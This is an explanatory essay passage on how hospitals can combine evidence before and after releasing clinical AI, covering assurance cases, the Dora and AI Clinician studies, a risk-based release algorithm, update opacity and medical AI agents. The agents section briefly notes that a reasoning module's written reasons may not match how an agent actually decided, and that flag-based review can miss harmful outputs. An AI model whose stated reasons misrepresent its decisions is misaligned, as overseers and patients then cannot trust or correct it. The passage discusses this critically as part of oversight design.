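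The shared registry that Coleman and Pencina propose would make a large difference, and so would starting small. If the system works well, patients go without its help during each week of waiting. But in this example a silent trial at five hospitals takes less than seven weeks, so the choice isn't always between a very long study and immediate release everywhere. For a rare disease or a small group of patients, the same trial could take years. The case for learning after release is strongest in these situations, but monitoring also takes longest to find harm in them.

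## How can evidence from before and after release be combined?

A hospital that accepts less evidence before release on the condition that the system is monitored afterwards has to record what it knew at the start, which questions remained open and which results would make it stop using the system. Safety engineers do this with an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the UK's offshore oil industry, which formally adopted safety cases after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform and the public inquiry that followed.

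### The parts of a case

Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, divide an assurance case into a goal, claims about the system or project that together support the goal, evidence for those claims, and a warrant. "Warrant" is the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's term for the assumption that makes the evidence count in favour of the claim. For example, a knock at the door is good evidence that your friend has arrived only if you were expecting them at about that time.

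For the sepsis alert, one claim might be that version 2, with its threshold at 25, catches at least 60% of sepsis cases on a hospital's adult wards. The evidence might be a silent trial there. The warrant would be that future patients will resemble those in the trial and that the Sepsis-3 label identifies real sepsis. Someone who accepts the trial's figures could still reject the second assumption, which is a good reason to write it down. *Artificial intelligence in health care* similarly notes that writing a safety case exposes unstated assumptions.

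The claim covers one version, one threshold and one set of wards. It lapses if the developer updates the model, if the hospital moves the alert to its emergency department, or if monitoring shows that the alert now catches far fewer cases. Burr and Leslie call such arguments defeasible, meaning that new evidence can overturn them. They recommend writing the case in phases, starting with an outline of the evidence the team expects to need and adding results from design, testing and use as they arrive. Tests before release provide the first support for each claim, and monitoring then adds to that support or overturns the claim.

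### From safety to ethics

Burr and Leslie extend the method to goals such as fairness. They imagine a tool that estimates which incoming hospital patients are likely to get worse. Its developers want to claim that it advances health equity, so they first have to define equity and say who will use the tool and where. The developers then look for anything that could undermine the claim. For example, people who find it hard to reach a doctor may be missing from the data, so the developers ask outside experts to check. If they adjust the model to meet a fairness measure, they also need to justify that choice, for example with a decision by a group that represents patients and experts. The written case then records who chose the measure and why.

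Porter and colleagues offer a reusable template for arguing that using a system is ethically acceptable. They define use as acceptable if nobody the system affects could reasonably object to it. To support this claim, a team lists the benefits, risks and limits on autonomy for each group and judges whether they are fairly distributed. A system that helps most patients could fail this test if a few people bear all the risk and don't benefit.

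### Two attempts in health care

*Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) reports the first use of this template on a real system, Dora, made by Ufonia. Dora phones patients, most often after cataract surgery, and talks to them without a clinician on the line. In one study, it identified 94% of the patients whom an eye doctor would have flagged. In routine use, 742 of 1,015 patients completed the call, and 445 of those no longer needed an appointment.

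Over four workshops, the team found a problem that couldn't be detected from these figures. Individual clinicians can't usually refuse to use Dora, and they can do little once it starts calling a list of patients, but they may be blamed if it misses a complication. Kaas and colleagues call this a "moral crumple zone", a term from Madeleine Clare Elish. Clinicians might also burn out faster if Dora takes all the easy cases. Patients mostly consent just by staying on the line. The team suggested offering patients a human call instead, giving them a number to ring with concerns, and making clear who is responsible when something goes wrong.

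These are useful suggestions, but the evidence that Dora is ethically acceptable is weak. Three of the six authors worked for Ufonia, and the other three, at the University of York, had helped develop the template. The workshops had not yet included patient representatives, although the test depends on what the people affected could reasonably reject. The team found no clearly unacceptable distribution of risks, but only by assuming that the limits on autonomy weren't excessive, which it had not settled. Dora was already in routine use, so this case wasn't used to decide whether to release it.

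Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, used safety assurance to change a model before anyone used it on patients. The model, called the AI Clinician, recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure-raising drugs for intensive-care patients with sepsis. The team defined four dangerous decisions, such as giving the maximum dose of those drugs to someone whose blood pressure is already high. In past records, clinicians made one of these decisions at 2.2% of 984,269 data points. After the team retrained the model to penalize these decisions, it recommended them at 1.9%.

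That supports the narrow claim that the model recommends four listed mistakes slightly less often than clinicians made them. Festor and colleagues counted the mistakes in the same records they had used to train the model. Some of the clinicians' decisions counted as mistakes may have been right, because a patient with a certain kind of brain bleed may need unusually high blood pressure. The team had not yet tested the model in a working hospital, and it calls its approach necessary but not sufficient.

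### An algorithm for deciding when to start

An assurance case doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?* (Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu, 2025) proposes a decision algorithm, a fixed series of questions for clinicians and administrators. The evidence and oversight required depend on a system's risk, not on whether anyone can interpret it. The paper's main example is Consent-GPT, a proposed language-model tool that would talk to patients in the weeks before surgery as part of obtaining their consent.

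1. Is there a reasonable scientific case for using the system? The hospital rejects it only if the justification is absent or very weak. For Consent-GPT, Allen and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which language models gave clinical information about as well as doctors.
2. What could go wrong in practice? The hospital looks for practical, ethical and legal problems and tries to fix them. Consent-GPT might be biased towards rich countries, and no similar tool had market approval when they wrote.
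3. Do the expected benefits outweigh the risks? Consent-GPT could give patients more time to decide, but it might also give false information or fail to notice that someone is under pressure. Allen and colleagues rate it as moderate risk.
4. What conditions should apply? High-risk systems need approval from a research ethics committee, human oversight and early studies of safety. Moderate-risk systems need approval, oversight and a comparison with usual practice, such as a randomised trial. Minimal-risk systems can go straight into use with monitoring.
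5. Is the system worth its cost, and must patients agree to it? Patients could choose a human clinician instead of Consent-GPT. A hospital could introduce a tool that patients never deal with directly without asking them.

The first three steps rely on evidence from before release. The fourth adds evidence from use, and the hospital must reclassify a system if monitoring or an update changes its risk. This approach lets scarce reviewers focus on the systems most likely to hurt someone. But for minimal-risk systems, nearly all the protection comes from monitoring, which many hospitals do poorly.

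Allen and colleagues would let hospitals introduce AI for diagnostic images with regular monitoring and audits, and they don't mention ethics approval for it. The Toronto kidney model also analysed images, and in its silent trial it did no better than chance on current patients. The algorithm allows a silent trial as part of the technical assessment but doesn't require one.

There is also a problem with the formula in the third step:

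risk = probability of harm × severity × uncertainty

expected benefit = probability of benefit × size × uncertainty

Uncertainty here is 1 divided by confidence, which runs from 0 to 1. Multiplying by uncertainty is sensibly cautious for risks, because a poorly understood harm counts for more. But it also makes a poorly understood benefit count for more, when it should count for less. Suppose a benefit worth 10 units has a 40% chance of happening. With confidence of 0.8, the expected benefit is 0.4 × 10 × 1.25 = 5. With confidence of 0.2, it is 0.4 × 10 × 5 = 20, so worse evidence makes the same benefit look four times as large. Multiplying benefits by confidence instead would give 3.2 at the higher confidence and 0.8 at the lower.

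A sensible committee would probably notice this, since Allen and colleagues want people to deliberate and chose not to set numerical cut-offs between risk categories. But without cut-offs, two hospitals could put the same tool in different categories and demand very different evidence. When it is unclear whether benefits outweigh risks, Allen and colleagues recommend asking a wide range of experts and considering the system for use if they reasonably disagree. Someone more cautious would respond to that disagreement by asking for another study first.

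The plan for overseeing Consent-GPT also has a gap. Staff would review every conversation at first, and later perhaps only those that the system, a clinician or the patient flagged. A patient who has been told something false about an operation has no reason to flag it, so the hospital should keep reviewing a random sample of unflagged conversations.

The algorithm also treats doubtful consent to the use of patients' data as one possible problem among many, and a system can go ahead despite it. If consent is required to use the records at all, the hospital should check it before weighing any benefits.

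### A case for the sepsis alert

The table shows an illustrative case in which a hospital with 600 sepsis cases a year wants to introduce the alert and requires it to catch at least 60% of them. A dagger (†) marks each cell that routine monitoring of predictions and outcomes cannot fill.

| Commitment | Evidence needed before release | Signal watched afterwards | Threshold for action | Who acts |
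|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm: missed sepsis | Silent trial on the hospital's own patients | Share of sepsis cases caught | 80 or fewer caught out of 151 | Clinical safety officer investigates and can switch the alert off |
| Harm: patients' health | Plan to start on randomly chosen wards † | Deaths and antibiotic use on wards with and without the alert, pooled across hospitals | Limit fixed in the trial plan | Trial's safety board stops the rollout |
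| Fairness: missed cases by group | Enough sepsis cases from each group in the silent trial | Share of cases caught in each group, pooled across ten hospitals | 80 or fewer caught out of 151 in any group | AI committee restricts the alert's use |
| Fairness: the label | Infection tests on a random sample of patients, whether or not anyone suspects infection † | The same tests on a new sample each year † | Clinicians overlook sepsis 10 percentage points more often in one group | Developer corrects the labels and retrains the model |
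| Consent | Approvals for each data set, and a check against the list of patients who opted out † | Audit of contracts and access logs † | One record used without permission | Privacy officer stops the use |
| Accountability | A named person with the power to switch the alert off, and a deputy † | Practice alarm twice a year † | Nobody responds within a day | Chief medical officer suspends the alert until someone is in charge |

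The hospital sees 151 cases in three months, enough for about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 60% to 50%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. A group with a tenth of the cases would take two and a half years to reach 151 at one hospital, so the table's test for that group uses cases pooled from ten hospitals.

The rows depend on one another. If the infection tests show that clinicians overlook sepsis in one group, the measured sensitivities are also wrong, because they were calculated from the same labels. If the alert appears to catch fewer cases, the safety officer should check the comparison between wards before abandoning the alert, since early treatment may have prevented the organ failure that would have confirmed some of its warnings.

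### When the developer changes the model

An update can undo much of this work even if the new version performs better. In 2025 the philosopher Joshua Hatherley described a problem called update opacity, in which users can't understand how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour.

Suppose the old version of an alert catches 80 of 100 sepsis cases and the new one catches 84. The new version might catch 12 of the 20 cases that the old one missed, but miss 8 that the old one caught. If most of those 8 patients are recovering from surgery, nurses on the surgical wards will rely on an alert that has become worse for their patients. The developer could still truthfully report an improvement, and the update could pass every test in a change plan that a regulator approved in advance.

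After an update, the hospital therefore has to work out which parts of its case still hold. The named person is still in charge. The approvals for the old training data still stand, but any new records need their own approvals. The silent trial and the figures for each group describe a model the hospital no longer uses. The comparison between wards might still be relevant, but somebody has to argue that the old and new models are similar enough.

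One practical check is to run both versions silently on the same patients and review the cases where they disagree. In the example, the versions disagree on 20 of the 100 patients with sepsis, and may also disagree on patients without it. Clinicians would learn which patients the update affects and could warn the surgical wards, but they still might not learn why. Hatherley considers other remedies, including explanations that compare the two versions, and finds limitations in each.

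### Agents that act with little review

The table assumes that a clinician sees each alert and decides what to do. *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) considers language-model agents that could make clinical decisions with little or no human review at the time. In one hypothetical case, an agent manages the care of a 67-year-old with advanced pancreatic cancer who wants aggressive treatment whatever the prognosis. Recommending palliative care would override the patient's wishes, but the side effects of aggressive treatment may hasten the patient's death.

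They propose several safeguards within the system. A separate ethical reasoning module would review the agent's decisions and record the trade-offs it considered. A person would have to step in when a decision crossed a preset limit, such as by calling for an irreversible treatment, and the record would include that person's name. The agent would also draw on a profile of the patient's values, updated as circumstances change. This could meet Pozzi and Durán's demand that a patient's values be able to change a recommendation.

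Institutions would provide other safeguards. Hospital ethics committees would get training and tools for reviewing agents' decisions, and an international body would maintain a public collection of ethical test cases. Regulators would allow sandboxes, which are closely supervised, time-limited trials in real clinics.

Bisson and colleagues report no tests of any of these proposals. The ethical reasoning module is the most doubtful, because it may be another opaque model, and its written reasons may not match how the agent reached its decision. Regulators would need evidence that the module catches bad decisions, as well as evidence about the agent itself. The preset limits are easier to check. A hospital can block an agent from ordering chemotherapy without a doctor's signature, and test the block before release. But limits on single decisions won't stop an agent from making many small mistakes,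 such as repeatedly delaying a blood test. To find those, someone has to review a random sample of the agent's ordinary decisions.

### Paperwork that confirms what its authors want

People who set out to show that a system is acceptable tend to look for evidence that it is. Burr and Leslie describe a notorious example, the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. After one was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, an independent review found that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". Preparing it had become a box-ticking exercise.

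Burr and Leslie reply that publishing the whole argument makes its weak points easier to find. This is true only if someone independent reads it and has the power to act. They also acknowledge that there is no conclusive evidence that safety cases make systems safer. The effect is hard to measure because the accidents that safety cases are meant to prevent are rare, and industries write safety cases in very different ways.

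The cases for Dora and the AI Clinician carry some of the same risk. The Dora team made its claims about benefits and risks in early workshops and later gathered evidence to support them. Festor and colleagues tested the AI Clinician against dangers they had chosen themselves. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* adds that cases built around the AI's properties don't fully cover how clinicians use it. A hospital could reduce the bias by paying someone outside the project to write the strongest argument against release, and by deciding, before anyone sees the results, under what conditions it would switch a system off.

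In England, the more basic problem is that hospitals often have no case at all. NHS safety standards require one from a product's maker and another from each organisation that uses it. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations. Of the tools with assurance data, 17.3% had both documents and 70.1% had neither. The figures cover digital health tools in general, not only AI, and some organisations may have done safety work that they couldn't document. No central body checks compliance. According to SCSC, a network of safety specialists, the NHS has been reviewing the standards to reflect newer technology, including AI, and its consultation closed in September 2026.

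An ethical case would take these organisations more work than the safety case that many of them haven't written. Burr and Leslie suggest reusable templates and shorter cases for low-risk projects, which would help with the maker's share of the work. Each hospital would still have to write about its own patients and staff, which seems harder to get done. Thirteen organisations in the NHS study had both documents for every tool. Another 12 had the maker's document for every tool, but only three had their own.
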